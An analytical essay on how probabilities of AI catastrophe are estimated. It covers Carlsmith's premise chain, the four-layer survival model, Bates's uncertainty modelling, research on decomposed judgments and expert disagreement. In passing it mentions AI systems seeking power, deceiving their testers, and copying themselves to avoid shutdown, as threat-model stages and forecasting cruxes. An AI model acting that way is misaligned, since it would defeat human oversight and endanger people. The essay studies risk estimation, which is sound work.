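Carlsmith tried to guard against bias by restating his argument in positive terms, as a list of ways things could turn out well. For example, the AI systems might not be feasible, or safe ones might not be much harder to build. This version gives a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. But each item on the list only negates a premise of the original argument, so the arithmetic is the same, and any one item is still enough to avoid catastrophe.

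Soares considers a case in which humanity survives to 2070 only if three things go right: it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem turns out to be fairly easy, and researchers take it seriously and competently. A cautious person might give these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares uses these numbers, which he doesn't endorse, to show that moderate guesses can yield a high or low estimate of risk, depending on whether survival or catastrophe requires every condition to hold.

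Carlsmith found the example helpful but doubted that survival needs all three conditions. A careless research community might still solve an easy problem. So the 22.5% chance of survival is too low if survival is possible when a condition fails, just as Carlsmith's 5% chance of catastrophe is too low if catastrophe can occur when one of his premises is false.

Lifland made a related point by analogy with board games, in which good players think about positions from which they are almost sure to win. Lifland thinks people should ask how humanity could reach such a position, in which nobody will ever deploy an AI system that disempowers everyone. Readers of Carlsmith's premises can easily imagine one system or group of systems, ask whether it causes a disaster, and forget how many developers there may be. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 developers each have an independent 5% chance of releasing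 a system that causes a catastrophe. Each developer looks fairly safe, but the chance that at least one of them releases such a system is 64%.

Carlsmith replied that asking about a good future in general would bring in too many other issues, such as nuclear war and people misusing AI that works as intended. He agreed that it matters whether the world reaches a state where no developer deploys such a system.

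The chance of catastrophe and the chance of avoiding it must add up to 100%, so in principle the framing should make no difference. But someone might estimate a 5% risk from Carlsmith's list and a 40% chance of safety from Lifland's. Those add up to only 45%, so at least one estimate must be wrong, and they would not have noticed the error if they had used only one list.

### A ten-stage forecast meets the evidence

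Most of these estimates can't be checked until 2070. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), by Ted Sanders and Ari Allyn-Feuer, offers a better test because its argument has an earlier deadline and more stages. It multiplies ten factors to estimate a 0.4% chance that, by 2043, AI will be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less.

| Stage | Estimate in 2023 | Position in late 2026 |
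| --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithms for human-level AI | 60% | Estimate looks too low |
| AI learns faster than people | 40% | Too low for much computer work, open for physical skills |
| Human-level work costs under $25 an hour | 16% | Achieved for many software tasks, open for most other work |
| Cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | Open |
| Massive growth in chips and power | 46% | Under way |
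| No derailment by regulation, AI-caused delay, war, pandemic or depression | 70%, 90%, 70%, 90%, 95% | Open |

No stage is complete, because each one concerns nearly all human work, not only the parts computers do well. But by late 2026 AI systems had proved famous mathematical conjectures and often finished software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. The probabilities for the three software stages, which multiply to 3.8%, now look far too low. If we replace them with illustrative values of 95%, 90% and 60% and leave the other probabilities unchanged, the total rises from 0.4% to about 5%.

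The stage about the cost of running the systems affects the result most. If that stage were certain and nothing else changed, the result would be 2.5%, well above the "less than 1%" in the title. A reader in 2023 could have found this by changing one factor at a time, and would then have known to watch for news about that cost.

Yudkowsky's complaint about conditional probabilities also applies, though it explains less than one might expect. If the world has scaled up chips and power by 2043, then no war or depression has prevented it. On that reading, the last five factors should be close to 100%, which raises the total from 0.4% to 1.1%. Sanders and Allyn-Feuer could answer that their earlier stages describe what would happen if nothing interfered. The modest odds on robots and chips are harder to defend. AI that can do most intellectual work could also help design robots and factories,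 so success at the first stages should raise the later probabilities a good deal.

Even if the 0.4% were right, we could infer little from it about the risk of catastrophe. Sanders and Allyn-Feuer point out that superhuman AI that is expensive to run would fall well short of their standard. It would fail their cost requirement, and perhaps their robot requirement, but it could satisfy Carlsmith's first premise. The 0.4% therefore can't replace his 65% in the multiplication, because the two numbers are probabilities of different things.

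### Four layers of protection

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) start from four ways humanity could survive. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful (a technical plateau), or people might ban the research (a cultural plateau). If neither happens, powerful systems might have goals that make them leave us alone (alignment), or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones (oversight). They treat these as layers of safety, and humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. By "destroyed" they also mean near-extinction or the loss of people's ability to control their own lives, and they consider the next few thousand years.

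If each of the four layers has a 50% chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. An optimist who gives each layer a 90% chance gets 0.01%, and a pessimist who gives each a 10% chance gets 66%. A ninefold difference in the estimate for each layer therefore produces a 6,561-fold difference in the chance of destruction. The preprint wrongly calls this a 6,561-fold difference in the chance of survival. The chance of survival is 99.99% for the optimist and 34% for the pessimist, about a threefold difference.

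Cappelen and colleagues make better use of the model when they work backwards from an estimate of the total risk. Suppose someone gives the two plateaus together at most an 80% chance. To estimate the risk at below 5%, that person must also be at least 75% confident that alignment or oversight will work. This shows people who dismiss the risk what else they must believe, without requiring agreement about the right probabilities.

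Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, examines the 50% figures, which are meant to express ignorance. The layers overlap, because the best way to oversee a powerful AI system may be to use another one, which works only if that one is aligned. Grossi therefore splits oversight into methods that depend on aligned AI and methods that don't, and treats them as equally likely. If alignment has failed, only the methods that don't depend on it are left, so oversight has a 25% chance of working instead of 50%. The risk is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75, or 9.4%. He calls this an increase of roughly 33%, but going from 6.25% to 9.375% is an increase of 50%.

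A ban on research is also a crude form of oversight, so Grossi divides oversight into methods that need alignment, methods that need a ban, and methods that need neither. If alignment and the ban both fail, oversight has a one in six chance of working, and the risk rises to 10.4%.

He also considers survival stories that nobody has thought of. Adding one catch-all layer with a 50% chance of working halves the original 6.25% risk to 3.1%. If the catch-all contains four separate stories, each with a 50% chance, the risk drops to 0.39%. The estimates so far differ by a factor of 27, although they all start from the same professed ignorance.

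Neither adjustment is necessary. Cappelen and colleagues define the chance of oversight as its chance after the other layers have failed, so someone who considered that situation and still chose 50% has nothing to correct. Someone who gave the unknown stories 50% as a group can also keep that number after learning there are four. Grossi relies on the principle of indifference, which he acknowledges is controversial. It says we should give equal probabilities to possibilities we can't tell apart. His calculations are a good reason not to use it here, because the answer depends on how finely someone divides the possibilities. Counting states caused the same problem for the power-seeking theorems.

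Grossi has another objection that better numbers wouldn't fully answer. A failed attempt to ban AI research might leave people worse at overseeing AI, because funding for the research had dried up and their methods of control were out of date. The model includes whether a ban succeeds but not whether anyone tried one, so someone using it to choose a policy would need to add that branch.

The philosopher Leonard Dung also raised the problem of missing survival stories, and suggested that the four-layer model gives only an upper bound on the risk. In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues agree in principle and accept a fifth story, in which aligned AI systems keep misaligned ones in check, but they doubt that the overestimate is large. They argue that if you list the obvious reasons why a friend might miss your party, it would be odd for the friend to stay away for some other reason. But people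 know from experience why friends miss parties, and nobody has seen a civilisation live alongside machines much more capable than itself.

A list of the conditions for catastrophe has the opposite bias. Carlsmith describes his 5% as a lower bound, because power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if one of his premises were false, and says he would add a percentage point or two for this. Dung proposed using both kinds of list to set upper and lower bounds on the risk. Both lists would have to be about the same event, but Carlsmith's number covers one kind of catastrophe before 2070, while the four layers have to hold for thousands of years.

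## What changes when the probabilities in the chain are uncertain?

Carlsmith's 5% is the product of six single numbers. A modeller can instead give each stage a range of values and use a computer to combine the ranges. This method changed the answer to a famous question in astronomy. Alex Bates, who usually models health economics, later argued that it also lowers the estimated risk from AI.

### Why an empty galaxy is no surprise

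In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues where all the aliens were. Our galaxy has so many stars that even modest values in the Drake equation imply many civilisations, yet nobody has seen a sign of one. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) traces the puzzle to using a point estimate, a single best guess, for every factor.

In a toy example from Sandberg and colleagues, nine factors multiply to give the chance that a civilisation arises around a given star. If every factor is exactly 0.1, that chance is one in a billion, and a galaxy of 100 billion stars should contain about 100 civilisations. The probability that it contains none is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. If each factor could instead be anything from 0 to 0.2, with all values equally likely, each factor still averages 0.1 and the average number of civilisations is still 100. But when Sandberg and colleagues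 drew the nine factors at random many times, the galaxy was empty in 21% of the draws. A few small factors make civilisations very rare, while draws in which nearly every factor is close to 0.2 produce thousands and keep the average up.

They then did this for the Drake equation itself, once by randomly recombining published estimates of each factor and once by choosing ranges that reflected their own reading of the science.

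| Source of the ranges | Mean number of civilisations | Median | Chance we are alone in the galaxy | Chance we are alone in the observable universe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published estimates, recombined | 53 million | 100 | 30% | 10% |
| The authors' own ranges | 27 million | 0.32 | 52% | 38% |

The median can be below 1 because each draw gives an expected number of civilisations, not a count.

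The second row depends heavily on how little anyone knows about the origin of life. Sandberg and colleagues let the rate at which life starts vary over some 200 orders of magnitude, and someone who thinks chemists know more than that will get a smaller chance of an empty universe. But even the published estimates, which are much less spread out, give a 30% chance that we are alone in the galaxy, which is enough to make the silence unsurprising.

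The result also weakens an argument about human extinction, which takes the silence as a sign that civilisations tend to destroy themselves. In Sandberg and colleagues' model, the silence mainly raises the probability that life rarely starts, because how often life starts is the most uncertain factor. It is very weak evidence about how long civilisations last.

### Bates's 1.6%

Bates, who posts online as Froolow, applied the method to AI in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, using a 2022 survey of 42 readers of Astral Codex Ten, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, where people often discuss AI risk. Fourteen described themselves as experts, at least marginally. All 42 were asked for probabilities for a six-stage chain adapted from Carlsmith's. The chain assumes that someone invents human-level AI and excludes catastrophes that people deliberately cause with it. A computer picked one answer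 at random for each stage, from any respondent, and multiplied the six, repeating this 5,000 times.

About 51% of the products were below 3%, and around 5% were at 50% or higher. Bates concluded that the risk is more likely than not below 3%, and gave 1.6% as the headline estimate. The 3% threshold mattered because the Future Fund, the grant-maker whose contest Bates wrote the essay for, had named it as a figure that would make it change direction. Open Philanthropy later gave the essay a third prize of $25,000, but noted that its judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries.

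The 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds, which is an unusual kind of average. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. To average two forecasts this way, you multiply their odds, take the square root and convert the result back into a probability. The ordinary average of 1% and 50% is 25.5%, but this method gives only 9.1%. Much of the discussion in the comments was about whether this was the right average.

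### Four uncertain stages

Suppose a catastrophe requires four independent stages, and the probability of each is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. There are then 16 equally likely combinations of probabilities. Imagine 10,000 worlds for each combination, or 160,000 in all.

| Stages with probability 0.9 | Number of combinations | Risk in each world | Expected catastrophes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
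| 4 | 1 | 65.61% | 6,561 |
| 3 | 4 | 7.29% | 2,916 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.81% | 486 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.09% | 36 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.01% | 1 |

The median risk is 0.81%, but 10,000 of the 160,000 worlds suffer a catastrophe, so the mean risk is 6.25%. Someone who doesn't know which world they live in should use the mean as their chance of catastrophe. An insurer who used the median would expect about 1,300 claims and receive 10,000. The mean is still the right figure when each world can suffer the catastrophe only once, because it weights the risk in each kind of world by the chance of living there.

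Setting each stage to 50% and multiplying also gives the mean. When stages are independent, the mean of the product equals the product of the means, so spreading out the probabilities lowers the median but doesn't change the chance of catastrophe. Bates argues that high and low draws don't cancel out, because after one stage at 10% even a later stage at 100% can't bring the product back up. This explains why the median falls, but the draws do cancel out in the mean, because catastrophe is so much more likely in the rare worlds where every stage is likely.

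Now suppose a single hidden cause, perhaps how careful companies and governments are, makes all four probabilities either 90% or 10%, with equal chance. Each stage still averages 50%, but the mean risk is now the average of 65.61% and 0.01%, or about 33%. The chain rule gives the same answer if every probability is conditional on the earlier stages. The first stage has a 50% chance. If it happens, the careless case becomes nine times as likely as the careful one, which raises the chance of the second stage to 82%. The third then has an 89% chance and the fourth 90%, and multiplying all four gives 33%. Someone who keeps using 50% for the later stages is making the mistake Yudkowsky described.

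The Fermi question is different because an average number of civilisations is not a probability. Bates quotes an example from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which God flips a coin and creates 10 billion alien civilisations on heads and none on tails. The average is 5 billion, but there is a 50% chance that there are none. If the expected number is N, the chance of an empty galaxy is about e^−N, so the modeller has to calculate this chance for every possible N and then average the results. Sandberg and colleagues corrected the error of putting a single typical N into the formula. This error doesn't arise with a one-off catastrophe, because the number of catastrophes is either 0 or 1 and its average is the probability that the catastrophe happens.

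Ted Sanders, who had entered his own ten-stage forecast in the same contest, drew this distinction in a comment on Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (2023). After rereading Bates's essay, Sanders accepted that it combined the views of different forecasters rather than splitting a single probability. He also agreed with the forecasting researcher Jaime Sevilla, another commenter, that treating the stages as independent was the greater error.

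### One survey, six answers

Bates answered readers' questions with further calculations, which together show how much the results depend on the method. All the figures below come from the same survey.

| Calculation | Simple mean | Geometric mean of odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average the answers for each stage, then multiply | 9.7% | 18.7% |
| Shuffle answers between respondents, multiply, then average | 9.7% | 1.6% |
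| Multiply each respondent's own answers, then average | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Bates presents the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% as the effect of taking uncertainty into account. With simple means there is no fall, as we would expect from the four-stage example. The fall appears only because the geometric mean of odds gives very different results when applied to single stages than when applied to whole products. Bates admitted in the comments that switching between the two was "a tiny bit naughty", but said other analysts had implicitly been multiplying averages in the same way.

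The bottom row shows the effect of shuffling. People who gave a high probability for one stage tended to give high probabilities for others, and shuffling breaks this link by combining a pessimist's answer on one stage with an optimist's answer on the next. The comparison is rough because some respondents skipped questions. The link may also reflect people's general mood about AI rather than a real connection between the stages. Bates found only modest correlations and thought independence was a reasonable assumption, but accepted that assuming it might have lowered the result considerably.

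Which average is right depends on what the spread in the answers represents. Sevilla defends the geometric mean of odds as the method with the best record for pooling forecasts of complex events, but would apply it to each forecaster's total, which gives 2.3% rather than Bates's headline 1.6%. For mutually exclusive possibilities, Sevilla recommends the simple mean. Bates describes the 5,000 products as worlds we might be living in. Such worlds are mutually exclusive, so on that reading the headline should have been 9.7%, as the commenter Zach Stein-Perlman pointed out. Keeping each person's answers together would raise that figure to 17.3%.

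Bates also asked respondents to estimate the total risk directly. The geometric mean of the odds they gave was 23.2%, ten times the 2.3% implied by their stage probabilities. At least some respondents must have given stage probabilities that multiply to far less than their direct estimate. Critics of long chains would expect this, but it doesn't show which answer was more careful.

The claim that the risk is probably below 3% also depends on which estimates Bates used. Only 35% to 40% of the products were below 3% when Bates used either the self-described experts' answers alone or adjusted figures from Carlsmith and his reviewers. At a reader's suggestion, Bates also removed extreme answers, including the lowest tenth for each stage, and the 1.6% figure rose to about 7%.

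### What the median can tell a planner

Bates's better argument is that an average can lead to bad decisions even when it is the correct probability. Suppose an electrician called Smith wired some of the houses in a neighbourhood. Smith's houses have a 50% chance of catching fire each year, and the others have a 1% chance. An owner who knows only the average might buy expensive insurance, but an owner who finds out who did the wiring can replace it if it was Smith or stop worrying if it wasn't.

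The independent version of the four-stage example can be used to calculate how much it would be worth to learn the true probabilities. Suppose a precaution would remove the risk entirely and costs 3% as much as the catastrophe would. A planner who uses the mean buys it, because 6.25% is more than 3%. A planner who uses the median doesn't, and faces an expected loss more than twice the price of the precaution. A planner who could first learn which combination is true would do better than both, because they would buy the precaution only in the five combinations out of 16 where the risk is above 3%. Including the small risk that remains in the other 11, their expected cost would be about 1.3% of the cost of the catastrophe. Perfect research would therefore be worth up to 1.7% of that cost, although the low median means it would probably show that the precaution isn't worth buying.

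This supports Bates's advice that funders should spend more on finding out whether the risk is high or low. The most informative question in the survey data was whether people could contain an AI system that had started to seek power.

The median is useful only if the different worlds correspond to facts that research could uncover. A 10% risk can mean equal chances of 9% and 11%, or a 90% chance of 0.1% and a 10% chance of 99.1%. The mean is 10% in both cases, but the median is 10% in the first and 0.1% in the second. Dividing the possibilities finely enough leaves only futures in which a catastrophe either happens or doesn't, so the median risk is zero for any catastrophe that is less likely than not.

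Bates's survey can't show which division is useful. Of two respondents who answer 50%, one may believe that survival depends on luck in 2040, while the other may be unsure whether the technical problem is almost trivial or almost hopeless. Research could reduce the second respondent's uncertainty but not the first's.

### When the form of the model is in doubt

The calculations so far change the numbers in Carlsmith's chain, or how people combine them, but not its list of stages. Doubt about the numbers is parameter uncertainty, and doubt about the model's form is structural uncertainty. Bates addressed structural uncertainty in a second essay, which replaces the chain with a race.

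Carlsmith's chain doesn't represent the order in which events happen before its 2070 deadline. Researchers might learn how to align AI systems, or a nuclear war or some other disaster might happen, before any AI system causes a catastrophe. Bates ran thousands of simulations to see which of these events came first, drawing the dates from the survey and holding the probability of each stage fixed at its mean. The estimated risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8% to 6.7%.

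The survey's median date was around 2055 for a catastrophe and 2060 for alignment. If both dates were certain, alignment would always come too late. Suppose instead that the catastrophe is due in 2045, 2055 or 2065, and alignment in 2050, 2060 or 2070, with each date equally likely. If the two dates are independent, alignment comes first in three of the nine combinations, so the risk falls by a third. If they move together, because faster progress in AI brings both forward, alignment is five years late every time and the risk doesn't fall. Bates drew the dates by the same shuffling method as before, which could pair one respondent's catastrophe date with another's alignment date, so this result also relies on independence.

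Some of the missing 3 percentage points also went to other disasters rather than to safe outcomes. And Bates treats alignment as a single discovery that removes the danger completely, though respondents may already have allowed for late solutions when they estimated whether AI would permanently disempower humanity. If they did, the race model counts those solutions twice. Bates says the new model is better suited than Carlsmith's to questions that involve time, but not simply a better model. For example, it estimates that inventing AI in 2070 instead of 2024 would roughly halve the risk. The original chain could not produce such an estimate with any choice of probabilities, because it has no variable for when AI arrives.

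Bates concludes that people who analyse AI risk examine one another's parameters closely but neglect structure. For the first essay, a search of online forums had found eleven numerical models: Carlsmith's and ten reviews that put new probabilities into the same chain. The complaint seems fair for numerical models of AI catastrophe at that time. It is less fair to the verbal debate, where, as Bates acknowledges, Soares had already criticised the structure of Carlsmith's argument.

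Model structure has received more attention since then, for example in the debate over the four layers of protection. Grossi concludes that the four-layer model can only give a risk estimate that depends on assumptions about unknown ways of surviving, partly because nobody can say how these would affect the known ones. Giving every parameter a wide range would not remove that dependence.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes both the structure and the parameters of catastrophe scenarios as contested, and reports that analysts usually convey this uncertainty through narrative or a set of scenarios instead of explicit probabilities. Bates's complaint therefore needs updating, because people now argue about structure but seldom calculate how much it matters. Structure can matter more than the refinements they do calculate. In Bates's survey, keeping each respondent's answers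 together raises the mean risk from 9.7% to 17.3%, a larger change than the race produces.

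## Can anyone supply reliable numbers for such a chain?

Someone has to assign a probability to each stage, whichever stages the modeller chooses. Carlsmith, Soares and the 42 people in Bates's survey all did this by judgment, because nobody has records of what happens when machines start seeking power. Psychologists have tested such judgments for half a century, usually on questions whose answers they could look up.

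### When splitting a question helps

In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) asked 151 business students to estimate quantities such as the weight of tobacco the United States produced in 1969. Half of them guessed directly. The rest answered a series of smaller questions, such as how many people smoked and how many cigarettes each smoker smoked a day, and the experimenters combined their answers. The direct guesses were more accurate in only one of 13 comparisons across different groups and quantities. On tobacco, 64% of the direct guesses were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of the combined answers.

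The method helped most on the questions the students knew least about. One question was about a radio contest in which Philadelphia high-school students sent in 66.5 million handwritten postcards. Splitting this question into parts cut one group's typical error from a factor of 831 to a factor of 148, which was still too large for the answer to be useful.

In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) looked for the limits of the method with 280 people and ten quantities, seven of which appear below. An error of 10 means the typical estimate was ten times too high or too low.

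| Quantity | Correct answer | Error of direct guesses | Error after splitting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide in a year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| US car accidents in a year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Area of the US in square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
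| Argentine immigrants to the US in a year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Splitting the question improved estimates for five of the six quantities in the millions or billions and worsened them for three of the four smaller ones. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the median gain on the large quantities as roughly 20-fold, but they got this figure by subtracting one error from the other. Dividing the errors gives a median gain of about fourfold.

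The method works when the parts are easier to estimate than the whole and the errors aren't all in the same direction. If two factors are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high. The method failed on the question about Argentine immigrants because people were as unsure about each part as about the total. MacGregor's later review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, repeats the warning that multiplication is especially sensitive to correlated errors.

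AI risk doesn't clearly meet either condition. The chance that humanity loses control after a trillion-dollar disaster is not obviously easier to judge than the chance of catastrophe overall. The errors are probably correlated too, since people in Bates's survey who gave a high probability for one stage tended to give high ones for others. MacGregor and Armstrong expected splitting to help with extremely small numbers as well as extremely large ones, so it might help a good deal if the true risk is one in ten million and not at all if it is 10%. People are arguing about which of these figures is closer to the truth.

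Who splits the problem may also matter. Armstrong and colleagues wrote the smaller questions themselves, without knowing the answers. In a side test, 11 students who wrote their own questions did worse on both problems than 11 who received a ready-made list, though with so few people the difference could be due to chance.

### Missing branches and longer lists

Engineers use fault trees, diagrams of the ways something can go wrong, to assess nuclear plants and other complex systems. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people notice when a tree is missing branches. Their tree showed why a car might fail to start. Some students saw all six main causes, such as a flat battery or a fuel problem, plus a branch for "all other problems". Others saw only three causes plus the "other" branch. Each student divided 100 failures among the branches they saw.

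Students who saw the full tree attributed 46.8% of failures to three causes and "other" combined. Students who saw a tree without those three causes should therefore have attributed about 46.8% to "other", but they attributed only 14%. Experienced mechanics did hardly better, attributing 21.5% to "other" when the answers of mechanics with the full tree implied 44.1%. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes a follow-up in which people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely to fail at all. Carlsmith added a percentage point or two for routes to catastrophe outside his premises, and the car experiment gives some reason to suspect that such allowances are too small. Allowances for unlisted ways of surviving may be too small for the same reason.

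In *Support Theory*, Tversky and Koehler (1994) offered a general explanation, which is that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. People judge an event more likely if you "unpack" it by listing the particular ways it could happen, and less likely if you unpack the alternatives.

Doctors' probability estimates can depend on which diagnoses are listed. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues gave 59 hospital doctors the same description of a young woman with abdominal pain. A randomly chosen half gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had the same list with three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. "None of the above" received 50% on the short list, but on the long list the three added diagnoses and "none of the above", which together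 cover the same possibilities, received 69%. Gastroenteritis fell from 31% to 16%.

In another test, 52 specialists read about a man who had just had a heart attack. Each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes, ranging from dying in hospital to living more than ten years. The average estimates for the four outcomes added up to 164%. When Redelmeier and colleagues asked medical students about only two outcomes, dying in hospital or surviving the stay, the averages added up to 99%. So estimates can pass a check that the two sides of a yes-or-no question add up to 100%, even when dividing the outcomes more finely would reveal a large inconsistency.

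There is also an effect in the opposite direction. Karmarkar and Kupor (2022), in *The Unlikelihood Effect*, told people that everyone had a 58% chance of catching an infection from a flea bite, then asked how likely it seemed on a scale without numbers. The average answer, converted to a score out of 100, was 56 when they mentioned one kind of flea and 61 when they listed seven. But when they also gave each kind its own small probability, with all seven adding up to 58%, the score fell to 48. In another experiment, a drug seemed less likely to cause headaches when an extra cause raised the stated risk from 70% to 70.001%. These results suggest that readers may underrate a total after seeing it broken into small pieces, but they don't show how someone would estimate an unknown risk, because people had already been told its size.

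Another bias makes detailed stories seem too likely. A story can't be more probable than any one of its parts, but *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) found that people sometimes judge it to be, because the whole fits their picture of the situation better than the part does. One of the better reasons to write a chain down is that multiplying the stages explicitly prevents this mistake, since the product can't exceed the smallest factor.

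These biases can therefore raise or lower a chain's final probability, depending on how the author describes each stage. Someone who has just read a list of ways an AI system could deceive its testers may give Carlsmith's third premise, that safe systems are much harder to build, a higher probability than someone who has just read a list of ways to catch such deception. Adding ten percentage points to each of his six probabilities, capping the last at 100%, raises his overall estimate from 5% to 12.7%, and subtracting ten points from each lowers it to 1.6%. A change of wording shifted the doctors' answers by well over ten points.

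Reluctance to sound overconfident can likewise make an estimate too high or too low. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal imagines a man who knows nothing about volcanoes and thinks it would be arrogant to put the chance of a huge Yellowstone eruption in the next 50 years below 5%. The scientific estimate is about one in 14,000, so avoiding extreme numbers has made his direct estimate of a rare event 700 times too high. The same habit makes the answer too low in a long chain whose stages are nearly certain, which is the multiple-stage fallacy.

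The format of the answer can affect an estimate more than anything in the argument. titotal quotes a survey of 912 college graduates by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people predict events. Asked for a percentage, the median respondent gave a 2% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, FRI gave people from the same sample some examples of rare events, such as being killed by lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median was one in 30 million, lower by a factor of 600,000. The examples may have lowered the second answer, or the percentage format may have raised the first, but at least one of the two medians must be badly wrong.

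### Eight weeks of argument

Members of the public may never have thought about the question, but in 2023 FRI studied people who had. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics for an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. All the worried participants were specialists in the field. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, and two were specialists. For eight weeks they read, argued online and on video calls, and looked for questions that might change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31.

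| Median estimate | Sceptics | Worried group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than people in over 95% of economically relevant domains of cognitive work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

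The two groups barely changed their estimates, and many participants who did change theirs gave reasons other than the arguments they had heard. Rosenberg and colleagues found that each side could summarise the other's case well, which is some evidence that misunderstanding doesn't explain the lack of change. But they recruited only 22 people, who strongly disagreed, so the result doesn't show how an undecided reader would respond.

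The third row of the table shows that both groups thought very capable AI would probably arrive by 2100. Dividing each group's final estimate by its figure in that row gives a rough chance of catastrophe, if such AI does arrive, of about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the worried group. Dividing medians is only approximate, but the gap is far too wide for that to matter. Nearly all of the difference therefore comes from what the groups expected to happen after that. They disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people in everything, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill every human, and how well society would respond. Carlsmith and Soares had also differed most on the later stages of their chain.

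Participants also searched for "cruxes", questions whose answers, known by 2030, would shift their estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The sceptics said that such a demonstration would move them more than theory had. The worried group would be somewhat reassured if years of further progress produced no such finding. One of the top cruxes was expected to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7 for a typical pair of opponents. Part of the reason is that if both sides expected a single question to settle most of their dispute, they would already be closer together.

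Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI abilities, which fill much of the public debate, were weak cruxes. The estimates rested on more general beliefs. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. The worried group was also readier to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics thought were a poor guide to the future. If the two groups differ over whether a long argument deserves any weight, working out its steps more carefully won't make them agree.

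### Should governments use the numbers?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) conclude that governments should disregard such figures. They argue that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic, and that all three fail for forecasts of extinction from AI.

Induction means estimating a risk from similar past events. Insurers predict a driver's accidents from the records of other drivers, but nobody has a comparable set of cases for extinction by AI. Even plentiful data might not be enough. titotal took a pattern that researchers had found in more than 13,000 terrorist attacks and extended it to an attack that kills everyone, which gave a probability of three in a billion over 50 years. He advises against taking this estimate seriously, because the pattern would have to hold over another seven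 orders of magnitude, and a slight bend in the curve could make the answer a thousand times smaller.

Deduction means calculating the risk from a trusted theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they know how the frequency of impacts falls with size and roughly how large an impact would have to be to ruin agriculture worldwide. No equally reliable theory describes how AI will develop or how governments will handle it. Narayanan and Kapoor give the assumption that human-level AI needs about as much computation as a brain as an example of a weak substitute.

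That leaves subjective probability, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They point to FRI's earlier forecasting tournament, in 2022, where people argued for months and still disagreed widely. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts gave 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave close to zero.

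Narayanan and Kapoor think we can't use people's track records to decide whether to trust their hunches here, as we often do elsewhere. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a forecast below 1%. If the two forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, it takes around a hundred million forecasts before the better one is 95% likely to have the higher score under a common scoring rule. They conclude that a habit of overestimating rare events is undetectable.

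That conclusion is too strong. If both forecasters answer the same questions, good and bad luck largely cancel out, and the number of questions needed falls to about 100,000, of which only 1,000 or so concern events below 1%. A simpler check needs fewer. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens, that is good evidence that the estimates were too high, because if the chances really were 1%, at least one event would happen about 95% of the time. The more serious difficulty is the lack of comparable cases. Someone who passed this test on rare events in medicine or politics might still have no idea how likely AI is to kill everyone.

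Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published figures are too high. People who think AI could transform the world are more likely to study it, and some scoring rules give an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, which encourages cautious forecasters to estimate high. They argue that a government restricting people's freedom owes them a justification that reasonable people can examine, and that a forecaster's estimate of 10% doesn't provide one. They don't object to extinction forecasts as an academic exercise. They recommend policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible.

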